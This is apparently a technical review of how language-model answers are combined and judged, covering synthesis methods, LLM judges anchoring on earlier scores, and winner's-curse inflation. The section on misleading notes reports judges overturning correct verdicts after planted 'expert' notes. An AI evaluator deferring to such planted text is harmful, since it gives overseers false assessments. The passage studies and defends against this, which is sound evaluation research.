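Mixture-of-Agents, a design from 2024, repeats this step in layers. Several models answer the question, the models in the next layer read those answers and write new ones, and a final model combines the last set. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) tested whether the models need to be different by comparing such mixtures with Self-MoA, which combines several answers from one strong model. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* sums up the result as showing that developers have to consider the candidates' diversity and average quality together. A weaker model may contribute something new, but it also adds mistakes that the synthesiser has to recognise.

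Developers can also train a model to combine answers. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained the very small model Qwen3 1.7B to do this and called the result AggLM. Each training example contained a maths problem and eight attempted solutions. The model wrote a new solution and received a reward of 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Training barely helped when all the examples were hard, meaning that the most common of the eight answers was wrong, or when easy examples heavily outnumbered hard ones. It worked well when the researchers kept all the hard examples and added some easy ones, up to half as many.

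### What to compare a synthesis with

Beating the average candidate is a low bar for a synthesis. A fair test needs four other comparisons:

- The synthesiser working alone, because a strong model may ignore the candidates and solve the problem itself.
- The best single candidate, or the model that usually writes it, because a developer could use that model and skip the synthesis.
- A majority vote, which costs almost nothing when answers are short enough to count.
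- One model with the same computing budget, because a synthesis needs several answers before it can start.

Zhao and colleagues' results cover most of these. The table shows the average percentage correct on four maths competitions with 30 problems each.

| Method | Eight answers from Qwen3 1.7B | Eight answers from Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer | 33.0 | 57.8 |
| Best-of-8, scored by a 72B reward model | 37.1 | 58.6 |
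| Majority vote | 42.4 | 65.3 |
| Synthesis by Qwen3 1.7B, untrained | 41.5 | 65.7 |
| Synthesis by AggLM (1.7B) | 46.5 | 68.9 |
| At least one of the eight is correct | 54.7 | 74.1 |

An untrained model that combined the answers did about as well as a majority vote, and training it to combine them added three to five points. Training the same small model to solve the same problems instead raised its accuracy only from 33.0% to 34.5%, so AggLM's gain came mainly from learning to combine solutions.

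The right-hand column is more surprising because Qwen3 1.7B solves only a third of these problems alone, yet its trained version improved on the answers of a model that solves well over half. A synthesiser can evidently be much weaker than the models whose answers it combines.

AggLM also used relatively few tokens, about 3,400 per synthesis, compared with about 10,800 per solution for Qwen3 1.7B. Combining eight solutions beat a majority vote over 16 on three of the four competitions, with little more than half as many generated tokens.

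### The Council study

The Council study tested synthesis on long answers, where a majority vote is impossible. It used 100 research questions from the DRACO benchmark, each with 16 to 77 marking criteria. None of the models could search the web. DeepSeek Flash, a held-out judge, scored every criterion from 0 to 4, and some criteria carried penalties for undesirable content. An answer that met every positive criterion without a penalty would score 100.

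Grok 4.6 combined answers from three other models in two ways. In direct synthesis, it read the three answers and wrote the final answer in one call. In two-stage synthesis, the Council method described earlier, it wrote notes on the three answers in one call, then wrote the final answer in a second call using only the question and those notes.

| Answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 alone | 50.19 |
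| Gemini 3.8 Flash (candidate) | 62.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (candidate) | 64.81 |
| Claude Opus 5 (candidate) | 70.52 |
| Direct synthesis by Grok | 69.12 |
| Two-stage synthesis by Grok | 70.98 |

Grok, the synthesiser, was the weakest solver of the four models, by more than 12 points. Some of that gap comes from the set-up. Grok ran at its default reasoning setting while the candidates ran at high effort, and its solo answers were about half as long as its syntheses. The study also kept any short or unhelpful answers, which may have pulled down Grok's average. But Grok's direct synthesis beat its solo answer on 83 of the 100 tasks, so a few failures can't explain the difference.

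Grok can't have gained 20 points by solving the tasks itself. The two-stage synthesis met only 21 of the 933 positive criteria that no candidate had met. Nearly everything of value in the final answers was already in at least one candidate, and Grok selected, reconciled and arranged it. Doing that well evidently takes less knowledge than answering the question. Claude, a stronger solver, might have done the job even better, but the study didn't try it as the synthesiser.

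The two-stage synthesis compares less favorably with the best candidate, Claude. It scored 0.47 points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to 1.61, and each won on 49 tasks. Including the candidates' output, the synthesis used about 70,400 output tokens per task, while Claude used about 24,000. No one tested Claude with the larger budget.

Synthesis is more attractive to a developer who doesn't know which model is best. Picking one of the three candidates at random would give an average score of 66.0, five points below the two-stage synthesis. A perfect selector, choosing the highest-scoring candidate for each task, would reach 72.35. That figure is slightly too high because the selector uses the judge's own scores, and errors in those scores inflate the result. Still, the synthesis was not clearly better than perfect selection.

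### Two judges and two model labels

A second judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, scored both kinds of synthesis, Grok's solo answers and Claude's answers on 30 of the tasks. Both judges scored the two syntheses far above Grok alone. They also scored the two-stage synthesis above the direct one, by 2.5 points (DeepSeek) and 2.8 points (GLM), but neither difference was statistically clear. The judges agreed on which synthesis was better in 22 of the 30 tasks, but agreed on whether the two-stage synthesis or Claude's answer was better in only 18. Their scores for the same answer differed by 3.5 points on average, which is more than the gap between first and third place in the table above.

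A bigger problem for the extra stage is that its lead disappears when only answers with the same Grok label are compared. Over all 100 tasks, two-stage synthesis led direct synthesis by 1.87 points. Grok's answers were labeled either "grok-4.6" or "grok-4.6-build", and all the two-stage answers had the "build" label, but only 68 of the direct ones did. On those 68 tasks, direct synthesis led by 1.69 points and won 43 times to 20.

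On the other 32 tasks, two-stage synthesis therefore led by about 9.4 points, with 29 wins and 3 losses. Its entire overall advantage comes from these tasks, where the labels differed. A different version of Grok may have written worse direct answers for them. The labels don't prove this, and the researchers made the split after the experiment, so the reversal isn't firm evidence for direct synthesis either. But it leaves little reason to believe that the extra stage improves the answer. The two-stage method used three times as many output tokens as direct synthesis to combine the same candidates, and its clearest benefit is a set of notes that a person can check.

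### Rare points are the first to go

The study also counted how often a synthesis kept what the candidates got right. An answer met a criterion if the judge scored it 3 or 4 on that criterion.

| Candidates that met the criterion | Number of criteria | Also met by two-stage synthesis | Also met by direct synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,585 | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| Two | 582 | 85.7% | 79.6% |
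| One | 419 | 51.1% | 43.7% |
| None | 933 | 2.3% | 2.4% |

The two-stage synthesis kept about half of the points that only one candidate made. It lost 302 of the candidates' points, 205 of which only one candidate had made. This weakens the main reason for using several different models, that each may contribute something the others miss. Grok was instructed to keep useful unique contributions and warned that agreement doesn't establish truth, but the synthesis still somewhat favored points that several candidates shared.

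The true loss is probably somewhat smaller, because the judge may have been too generous to one candidate on a criterion and given the synthesis a lower score for the same content.

Grok also left some material out on purpose. One task asked about insurance for investigative journalists in the Balkans, and two candidates scored well for ranking the insurers. In its notes, Grok excluded any ranking not based on comparing the policies' wording. The synthesis got 1 out of 4 on that criterion and scored lower overall than all three candidates. Since none of the models could look up the policies, Grok's caution may have been better for a real user.

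Synthesis worked much better on a question about New Zealand's structural steel market. GPT-5.6 Sol supplied a table of employment figures, and Claude suggested ways to estimate unpublished production data. The notes included an instruction for the writer to present the table as a rough range, not as official statistics. The final answer scored 88.1, compared with 81.7 for the best candidate.

### Can a synthesiser rescue a correct minority?

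On questions with a short answer, the equivalent of a rare point is a correct answer that most candidates missed, which a majority vote always discards. AggLM's advantage over voting was largest when the most common answer had few votes, and it disappeared when nearly all eight solutions agreed.

*PoTRE* (Kankariya and Arık, 2026) measured these rescues on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. One model answers each question in four ways: by debating with a critic, by following a plan, by picking the best of eight attempts, and by ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The same model then reads the four answers and their explanations and settles on one. The table covers questions where a correct answer had fewer votes than a wrong one.

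| Model | Outvoted correct answers | Rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 140 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 170 | 33% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 206 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 209 | 22% |

Kankariya and Arık report a "net" accuracy gain of 2.1 to 2.4 percentage points from these rescues. But those figures are the number of rescued answers divided by the number of questions, without subtracting the cases where the model overturned a correct majority. The real advantage over voting is therefore probably smaller.

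The final step also needs some agreement among the answers. When Gemini 3 Flash's four answers were all different, at least one was correct 20.7% of the time, but the final answer was correct only 5.8% of the time, compared with about 5.2% for picking at random. These are also the hardest questions, so the model may have been unable to judge the answers, as judges often are on questions they can't solve.

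Whether rescues are worth the risk depends on how many correct majorities a method spoils. Let M be the share of questions where the majority is right, and m the share where the majority is wrong but a minority is right. If a method keeps a share k of the correct majorities and rescues a share r of the correct minorities, its accuracy differs from that of a majority vote by

m × r − M × (1 − k).

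*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for a method called AgentAuditor. The method splits each solution into steps and merges matching steps into a tree. Wherever the solutions diverge, a trained model reads the shared steps and the next few on each branch, then picks a branch. In one word problem, the model rejected one branch for mixing up quantities from different pizza sizes and another for adding Kate to the headcount.

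On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, AgentAuditor chose the majority's answer 97.3% of the time when it was correct, and a minority's answer 65.4% of the time when only that minority was correct. If the majority is correct on 80% of problems and only a minority is correct on another 10%, those rates would raise accuracy by about 4.4 percentage points over majority voting. On harder competition problems, the rates were 91.7% and 81.8%.

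Yang and colleagues also had a model solve each GSM8K problem again. It kept the correct answer in only 76.9% of cases where the majority had it, and reached it in 34.7% of cases where only a minority did. With the same M and m, these rates would lower accuracy by about 15 points. For these small models, comparing solutions where they diverge was much more reliable than solving the problem again.

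An ordinary judge apparently did badly too. It chose the correct answer 89.6% of the time when the majority had given it, but only 6.7% of the time when a minority had. Those rates would put it far below majority voting, yet in the paper's overall GSM8K results the judge scores about 83% and majority voting about 84%. The rates may come from an atypical set of questions, so they probably make an ordinary judge look worse than it is.

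AgentAuditor selects one line of reasoning and doesn't write a new answer. PoTRE also selects on Humanity's Last Exam, although it calls the step synthesis. The correct answers they recover are therefore evidence for careful choosing more than for combining. Neither method helps when every candidate is wrong, except by luck.

AggLM can sometimes reach a correct answer when every attempt it is given is wrong, because it writes a full solution. In one geometry problem, all eight attempts were wrong, and AggLM solved much of the problem itself. It redid the calculation and got 510, which matched none of the attempts. It considered one attempt's answer of 508 but kept 510, which was correct.

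### Does a stronger synthesiser help?

Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) directly tested a stronger synthesiser in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*. Their system, AggAgent, combines several runs in which an AI agent searched for information on the same question. Eight runs are too long to fit into one prompt, so the synthesiser reads the final answers first, then searches the runs for evidence and reads the parts it needs.

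GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open model, ran eight times on each question in six benchmarks. Either GLM or the stronger MiniMax-M2.5 then combined the runs. The last two rows show MiniMax's results on its own.

| Model that made the runs | Model that combined them | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM, one run | None | 30.0 |
| GLM, eight runs | GLM | 47.9 |
| GLM, eight runs | MiniMax | 48.6 |
| MiniMax, one run | None | 44.0 |
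| MiniMax, eight runs | MiniMax | 57.3 |

When MiniMax combined GLM's runs, the score rose by 18.6 points. It rose by 17.9 when GLM combined them itself, which means the stronger synthesiser added only 0.7. Having MiniMax produce the runs as well added another 8.7, so the quality of the runs mattered far more than the strength of the model that combined them.

GLM nearly matched MiniMax when it could look through the full runs for evidence, but trailed by more when it had less to read. With only the final answers, MiniMax scored 45.0 and GLM 42.6. With summaries of the runs, MiniMax scored 45.3 and GLM 41.2.

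Results vary widely between the tasks behind these averages. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, MiniMax scored 45.7% with a single run of its own but only 38.1% when it combined eight runs by GLM. A strong model may therefore do better by answering a question itself than by combining a weaker model's answers. The lower score doesn't prove that GLM's answers misled MiniMax, because MiniMax could search the web in its own run but not while combining.

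On HealthBench, a set of difficult medical questions that need long answers, the order reversed. MiniMax scored 9.7 alone and 26.7 when combining GLM's runs. But much of that gain may come from how AggAgent writes up the answer. GLM's score rose from 8.7 to 24.5 when it combined two of its own runs with AggAgent, and only to 28.0 with eight. When it combined two runs by reading only their final answers, it scored 10.5. On the other benchmarks, MiniMax averaged 50.9 alone and 53.0 when combining GLM's eight runs.

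### The case for writing a new answer

Cohere's *Making, Not Taking, the Best of N* (2025) argues against choosing a single candidate answer, because that discards anything useful in the others. It proposes Fusion-of-N, in which a judge model writes a final answer from the best parts of every candidate.

Lee and colleagues tested this idea by having AggAgent either write a new answer or adopt the answer from the best run. Writing a new answer worked better overall, and much better on tasks that called for a long report. They suggest that each run on a long report does some parts well, so picking one run means accepting its weak parts too. When the task was to find a specific fact, runs tended to be either right or wrong, and choosing one sometimes worked about as well.

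PoTRE shows a similar pattern. On Humanity's Last Exam, where PoTRE chose one answer from its four methods, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.9%, compared with 48.4% for the best single method and 46.0% for a majority vote over 16 attempts. On finance questions that needed a professional opinion, PoTRE merged the four answers into a new one, which scored 0.393 out of 1, compared with 0.344 for the best single method.

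A synthesis can in principle be right when every candidate is wrong, but this seems to be rare. When MiniMax combined GLM's runs on BrowseComp-Plus, it answered 72.7% of the questions correctly, while at least one run was correct on 72.0%. Lee and colleagues present this as a sign of real synthesis, but the difference is one question out of 150.

### One model with the same budget

Synthesis might also look good simply because it uses more computing. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared a single model with five multi-agent designs on questions that required linking several facts. They gave each the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning. They tested four models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families, and used the same model for every role within a design.

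With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single model was right 41.8% of the time on average, while the five designs ranged from 33.3% to 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the single model reached 42.6% and the best design 42.3%. The designs beat the single model only when the limit was 100 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning.

Two of the designs allow a rough comparison of combining and choosing. In one, a model combined the work of four others with different roles, such as solver and sceptic. In the other, it picked the best of several independent answers. Combining scored 38.1% against 33.3% for choosing at 1,000 tokens, but the two were level at 10,000.

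Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical argument. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single model has in front of it, including its own reasoning, and M the messages that several agents would pass on after reading C. Because M is computed from C, it can't contain more information about Y:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. A single model that made perfect use of C would therefore do at least as well as one that saw only the messages.

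Real models don't make perfect use of their context. When the researchers replaced 70% of the words in the material with random ones, passing the work from one agent to the next worked better than using the single model. The argument also doesn't cover a synthesiser that reads answers from different models, because those answers draw on what the other models learned in training, which isn't in C. Grok probably couldn't have written the Council answers from its own knowledge, however many tokens it had.

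The strongest argument against using weak generators with a strong synthesiser is the costs that Lee and colleagues report. Combining the runs adds only about 6% to the cost. But GLM's eight runs cost about 21.8 cents per question, mostly in search fees, while a single MiniMax run cost 3.9 cents. Two MiniMax runs, combined by MiniMax, scored 50.7 and cost 8.9 cents in total. Eight GLM runs, also combined by MiniMax, scored 48.6 and cost more than twice as much. A developer who can afford a strong synthesiser should first check what it would cost to have that model write the candidates too.

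## Does seeing an earlier score change the judge's next verdict?

Seeing an earlier score usually changes the judge's next verdict. In recent experiments, most judges gave an answer a lower score when the prompt included a low score from an earlier round. Judges that could check the work themselves still gave up many correct verdicts when a note contradicted them. Stronger judges weren't consistently better at resisting this influence. But earlier verdicts can also correct a judge's mistakes, so whether to show them depends on how often they are right.

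### Where earlier scores come from

When a system revises its answers, the judge often sees earlier scores. For example, a judge gives an answer 3 out of 5, the generator rewrites it, and the judge scores the new version with the 3 still in its prompt. Earlier scores can also come from a weaker judge that screens answers first and passes its verdicts to a stronger one. If one model scores the candidates and then writes the synthesis, its own scores may still be in its context as it writes.

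The biomedical system that Ribeiro and colleagues entered in the BioASQ competition comes close to this last design. Four models answered each question with up to six prompts and two sources of context, producing up to 48 candidate answers. The general design lets one judge both score and merge the candidates, but in the competition Gemini 2.5 Flash scored them and selected the best, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 merged those. Even if Claude never receives the scores, they affect the result because they determine which candidates it merges.

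On questions that ask for a list, the run that used only the top-scored answer got an F1 score of 0.315 in one round, and the run that used the top three got 0.323. The team's debate systems got 0.18 to 0.25. The scoring probably helped, but the team didn't test whether showing the scores to the synthesiser matters.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) uses one model to both judge and combine answers. Its judges rank candidate solutions to visual puzzles and may also propose a new solution that combines the correct parts of flawed ones. The system can't check these new solutions by running code, so they are more likely to contain mistakes.

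### Random scores below the pass mark

Anchoring is the tendency to move an estimate towards a number seen beforehand. In a classic experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries were in the UN. The estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar effect in eight judges. GPT-5.2 wrote 20 answers of moderate to good quality, covering summaries, code review, creative writing and factual questions. The judges scored each answer from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. They saw the answer alone, with a label calling it a revision, or with a label that also gave an attempt number and a prior score.

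The prior score was a random number below 4, because a system that revises only failed answers would never show a passing score. The answers never changed, so a judge that ignored the label would have given the same average score each time. The researchers attempted 192,000 evaluations and got 185,271 usable scores. The table compares the full label with no label.

| Judge | Change in score (0–5 scale) | Change in share of answers passed (percentage points) |
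|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The drop in score was statistically significant for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B, though it was tiny for Llama 3.3 70B. Scores from Claude and GPT-4.1, two of the most capable judges, fell the most. Among the Llama models, the smallest model's scores changed far more than those of the other two. The size of Claude's drop is uncertain because there were only 20 answers (95% interval 0.25 to 1.14). Average scores for code review hardly changed, while those for the other three types of answer fell by about 0.3.

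Kapetanovic and colleagues suggest that the presence of an earlier score may matter more than its value. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 with no label, 4.80 when the label called the piece a revision, and 4.36 when the label included a prior score. The first digit of its score changed from mostly 5 to 4, whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. But on a summary that the team used to test remedies, each extra point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27, a difference of almost 0.8 between priors of 1.0 and 3.9. The judge may be responding both to being told that the answer has already failed and to the number itself. The experiment can't separate these effects, especially as the full label also included an attempt number.

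### Wrong labels from an earlier judge

The same team also used 441 real messages from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. Llama 3 8B had classified the messages earlier and got about half right. GPT-4.1 then judged them with and without seeing an earlier label.

Llama had misclassified 222 messages. GPT-4.1 classified 48 of these correctly when it couldn't see Llama's label and 25 when it could, a fall of 48%. For the other 219 messages, the researchers replaced Llama's correct label with a wrong one. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these correctly without a label, and it changed 17 of those verdicts (10%) to match the wrong label.

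GPT-4.1 made most of the same errors as Llama even without anchoring, though. Of the 222 messages Llama mislabeled, GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong label to 146 without seeing Llama's labels and to 181 after seeing them. Across all 441 messages, GPT-4.1 was right on 215 with no label in view, slightly fewer than Llama's 219. Using GPT-4.1 as a stronger second judge would therefore not have improved overall accuracy on this task, even with Llama's labels hidden.

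### Judges that can check the work

A judge that can verify an answer has less reason to rely on someone else's verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four judges that could run code, query databases, inspect files or search the web. The judges assessed about 980 attempts by AI agents at tasks such as reorganising files, researching questions online and fixing software bugs. Each dataset came with an automatic check that supplied the reference labels.

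Each judge assessed an attempt three times, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers then added a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the attempt and confidently reached the opposite conclusion, and the judge assessed it three more times. The last column below shows accuracy if the notes appear only on attempts the judge had judged correctly before the note.

| Judge | Accuracy without notes | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy with misleading notes |
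|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 72.1% | 24% | 54.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 50.5% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 40%" is close to Opus's overall rate, but the rate was higher on some datasets. On one set of database tasks, Qwen3 changed 36 of its 47 correct verdicts. Opus was the most accurate judge without the notes, but misleading notes made it the least accurate.

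Sonnet resisted the notes much better, but it had produced the attempts in two of the five datasets and may have favoured its own work. On the other three, the notes overturned 21% of Sonnet's correct verdicts and 40% of Opus's.

In 75% of Opus's harmful changes and 67% of Sonnet's, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. One judge checked a database and confirmed that an agent had added all 200 customer records correctly. It wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but deferred to the expert and failed the work with 70% confidence. Without the note, it had passed the same work with 99% confidence.

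The two open models more often stopped checking too early or invented a reason to change their verdict. A panel of three models, including Opus, sorted the changes into these types, so the exact percentages are less certain than the flip counts.

The Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often when they took more checking steps, perhaps because harder cases need more steps. The open models did so less often as they took more steps.

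### When should an earlier verdict count?

An earlier verdict is evidence if its source is often right, so a judge that changes its mind isn't necessarily making a mistake. Let p be the judge's own probability that an answer is correct, and q the probability that the earlier verdict is right. If the earlier verdict was a fail and the two judges' errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives

new probability = p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q).

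In the database example, the judge was 99% sure the work was correct (p = 0.99). If the expert is right 90% of the time, that probability falls only to 92%, so the judge should still pass the work. A fail would be justified only if the expert were right more than 99% of the time. But if the judge had been only 60% sure, the same note should have lowered its confidence to 14%. These figures assume the judge's confidence is realistic, but judges tend to be overconfident.

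The judges in Brown and colleagues' tests did use evidence to some extent, because the notes changed wrong verdicts more often than correct ones. Opus changed 65% of its wrong verdicts and 38% of its correct ones, and Sonnet changed 33% and 11%.

About a third of the corrections came from a check that the judge had skipped the first time. In one case, an agent claimed that a film was on a director's list of favourites, but the website blocked the judge from reading the list. Without a note, the judge assumed the claim was true, but with a note that the work was incomplete, it found an archived copy of the list and saw that the film wasn't there.

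These counts give a rough idea of how accurate the notes must be to do more good than harm. Suppose that notes contradicting every verdict would spoil H correct verdicts and fix C wrong ones. Suppose also that real notes are right with probability q whether or not the judge is right, and change nothing when they agree with it. Showing them then raises accuracy if

q > H/(H + C).

For Opus, H is 287 and C is 150, so the notes would have to be right more than 66% of the time. For Sonnet, H is 78 and C is 81, so the threshold is 49%. Both thresholds would be higher if the notes tended to be wrong about the same attempts as the judge, as verdicts from a related model often are.

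How much a judge defers also depends on the wording and the claimed source. In a separate test, Sonnet checked failed attempts for several types of error, with a note listing errors it was supposed to find. Sonnet had previously left some error types unmarked, and the table shows how many of those it reported with the note.

| Claimed source of the note | Share of remaining error types reported |
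|---|---|
| Domain expert | 80% |
| Reviewer | 69% |
| No source | 62% |
| Automated checker | 54% |
| Earlier LLM judge | 38% |

A verdict from an earlier judge model had the least influence, but its effect was still substantial. In the main pass-or-fail test, even a hedged remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned an average of 11% of correct verdicts, compared with 31% for the confident expert.

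### Separating evidence from anchoring

An experiment can tell these apart by comparing how much a judge revises its verdict with how much it should have. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for models answering questions. A model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice and the adviser's stated accuracy, then answered again. In some versions the model could see its first answer, and in others the researchers replaced it with "xx".

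The researchers had recorded each model's initial confidence, so they could calculate how much the advice should have changed it. If a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%. Opposing advice changed the models' confidence more than it should have. The models were also less likely to change an answer when they could see that they had given it. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. A judge may therefore give too much weight to someone else's score and too little to new evidence against its own.

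A similar test for judges would need reference labels and real earlier scores, both high and low, some right and some wrong. The researchers would tell the judge how accurate the source of those scores had been and compare the judge's verdicts with the Bayesian calculation. To control for changes in the prompt, they would also need a version with no earlier score and one with an irrelevant number in its place. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) uses part of this approach, keeping an answer fixed and testing whether its score changes when the judge can see the surrounding discussion.

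Neither of the two main studies meets all these conditions. Kapetanovic and colleagues showed judges only failing scores or wrong labels, so they could measure harm but not the benefit of a correct earlier verdict. Brown and colleagues measured both, but their notes always contradicted the judge and included no figure for the expert's accuracy. Both teams chose which earlier verdicts the judges saw, so the results don't show how often a real pipeline would mislead its judge.

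### Reviewing real verdicts

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, showed judges their own real verdicts. Six models, including GPT-4o, first judged whether texts were harmful, truthful and so on, using datasets with 534 human-labelled items in total. Each model then acted as a "second-level judge", reading its full first response, including the reasoning, and correcting any errors it found.

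The results got worse for nearly every combination of model and prompt. For GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 0.01. The small Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B declined the most. When the researchers reran the judges without showing them their first verdicts, agreement between runs was above 95%, so a fresh second judgment would probably have changed little.

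The second look therefore took more computation without improving accuracy. This doesn't prove that seeing the first verdict caused the decline, because the reviewing task was also longer and more complicated. The models are now old, and a different model might have caught errors that a judge misses in its own work.

### What the remedies cost

Brown and colleagues tried four ways to make Sonnet less deferential. Before any remedy, the notes overturned 18% of Sonnet's correct verdicts in these tests, more than the 11% implied by the main results. How much each remedy changed that rate is therefore more informative than the rate itself.

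| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance based on the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass to audit "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The one-line instruction was the simplest remedy and prevented the most harm, but it also removed more than half of the corrections. At these rates, if Sonnet is right on 75% of attempts without notes, the instruction is worth adding when the notes are right less than about two thirds of the time. It may work less well in practice, because the researchers wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would see.

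Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a similar warning on one summary. The label lowered GPT-4.1's score by 0.43 with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with a warning to ignore earlier scores, and 0.63 with an instruction to reason step by step. The warning used 6% more tokens and the step-by-step instruction 18% more.

The warning worked better on the compliance messages. On the 219 that Llama had classified correctly, GPT-4.1 with the warning was right 74.4% of the time, with or without the planted wrong label. With the ordinary prompt and no label, it was right 76.3% of the time. On the messages Llama had got wrong, the warning raised the number GPT-4.1 corrected from 25 to 50 when Llama's label was shown. But with the same warning and the label hidden, it corrected 66.

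Hiding earlier scores is the most direct remedy, and it shortens the prompt. The developer also has to leave out comments and reasoning that reveal the verdict, which may mean starting a new conversation. A judge used twice can still inflate the grade of the answer it chose, even when no score is visible.

Hiding scores also discards whatever useful information they contain. A developer could keep that information by having the judge give its own verdict first, then using a program to combine it with the earlier score, with weights based on a labelled sample. The developer could also put the earlier judge's concerns in the prompt as things to check. When Sonnet looked for errors in failed attempts, it reported 46% to 65% of the remaining error types after reading notes that presented particular errors as fact, and 22% to 24% after reading notes that presented them as things to check.

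### Scores in view during synthesis

No published study appears to have tested a judge that sees its own real scores before it writes a synthesis, so the effect of seeing them is unknown. The closest comparison is *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, where the writer worked from notes without scores.

In the coat example, the judge gave the second candidate 7 for the correct price and the fourth candidate 5 for the correct percentage with the wrong price. If it sees those scores, it might rely on the second candidate and leave out the percentage. But they might also help it avoid the long, neat answer that scored 3. Even without scores, the Council left out about half of the points that only one candidate had made. Visible scores could make this worse if the synthesiser ignores low-scoring candidates.

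The existing experiments don't settle how strong the effect would be. When Brown and colleagues moved a note from the judge's system prompt, where developers put their main instructions, to the record of the agent's work, the note had a little over half as much influence. The effect may depend on where the scores appear, but the researchers didn't test a note among the judge's own earlier messages. Gemma's tendency to keep its own visible answers suggests that a model might also keep its own earlier scores when they are visible.

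A developer could test this by giving the same synthesiser the same candidates with no scores, with its own real scores, and with those scores shuffled among the candidates. A held-out judge would grade the final answers and count how many correct points they kept from low-scoring candidates. If the real scores didn't improve the answers, the developer could leave them out. If shuffling the scores made the answers much worse, the synthesiser would be relying on the scores more than on its own reading of the candidates.

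## Can the judge that chose an answer also grade it?

A judge usually overrates the answer it has chosen, because its own errors helped that answer win. Asking the same judge to grade the answer again removes only some of this bias. A separate judge that had no part in the choice removes more, if it makes different errors. The problem can grow when a developer trains weaker models on the judge's scores, or has them repeatedly revise their work to raise those scores.

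### How much choosing inflates a score

Each score is the candidate's true quality plus an error by the judge. The candidate with the highest score tends to be good, but it also tends to be overrated by the judge. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder has often overestimated the prize.

The size of the effect is easy to work out if quality (Q) and error (E) are independent and normally distributed. Let both have a standard deviation of 1, so that the scores have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of four draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.03, the constant used by Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. The winner's score is therefore

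1.03 × √2 ≈ 1.46

above the average candidate's. The real share of that lead is

σ²_Q / (σ²_Q + σ²_E),

which is one half here. The winner is 0.73 better than the average candidate, and the other 0.73 is error.

Choosing among the four answers was still worthwhile, since this judge gained 0.73, compared with 1.03 for a perfect judge. But reporting 1.46 as the benefit of best-of-four selection would be a mistake.

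With 16 candidates, the constant rises to 1.77, and the real gain and the inflation each rise to 1.25. A more accurate judge produces much less inflation. If the standard deviation of its errors is 0.5, the winner among four candidates scores 1.15 above average, of which 0.92 is real gain and 0.23 is error.

### Asking again, or asking another judge

Some of a judge's error is noise, which changes each time it scores the answer. The rest is a consistent bias, such as favoring a certain style of argument. If each accounts for half of the error variance, each contributes about 0.36 of the 0.73 inflation. Grading the answer in a fresh call draws new noise, which averages zero, but the bias stays the same. About 0.36 of the inflation therefore remains, even if the developer hides the earlier score to avoid anchoring.

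A held-out judge has its own noise and its own taste. If E₁ is the first judge's error and E₂ the second's, the inflation that remains is

1.46 × Cov(E₁, E₂) / (σ²_Q + σ²_E).

The table shows what four graders would report for the same winner.

| Who grades the winner? | Lead over the average candidate | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
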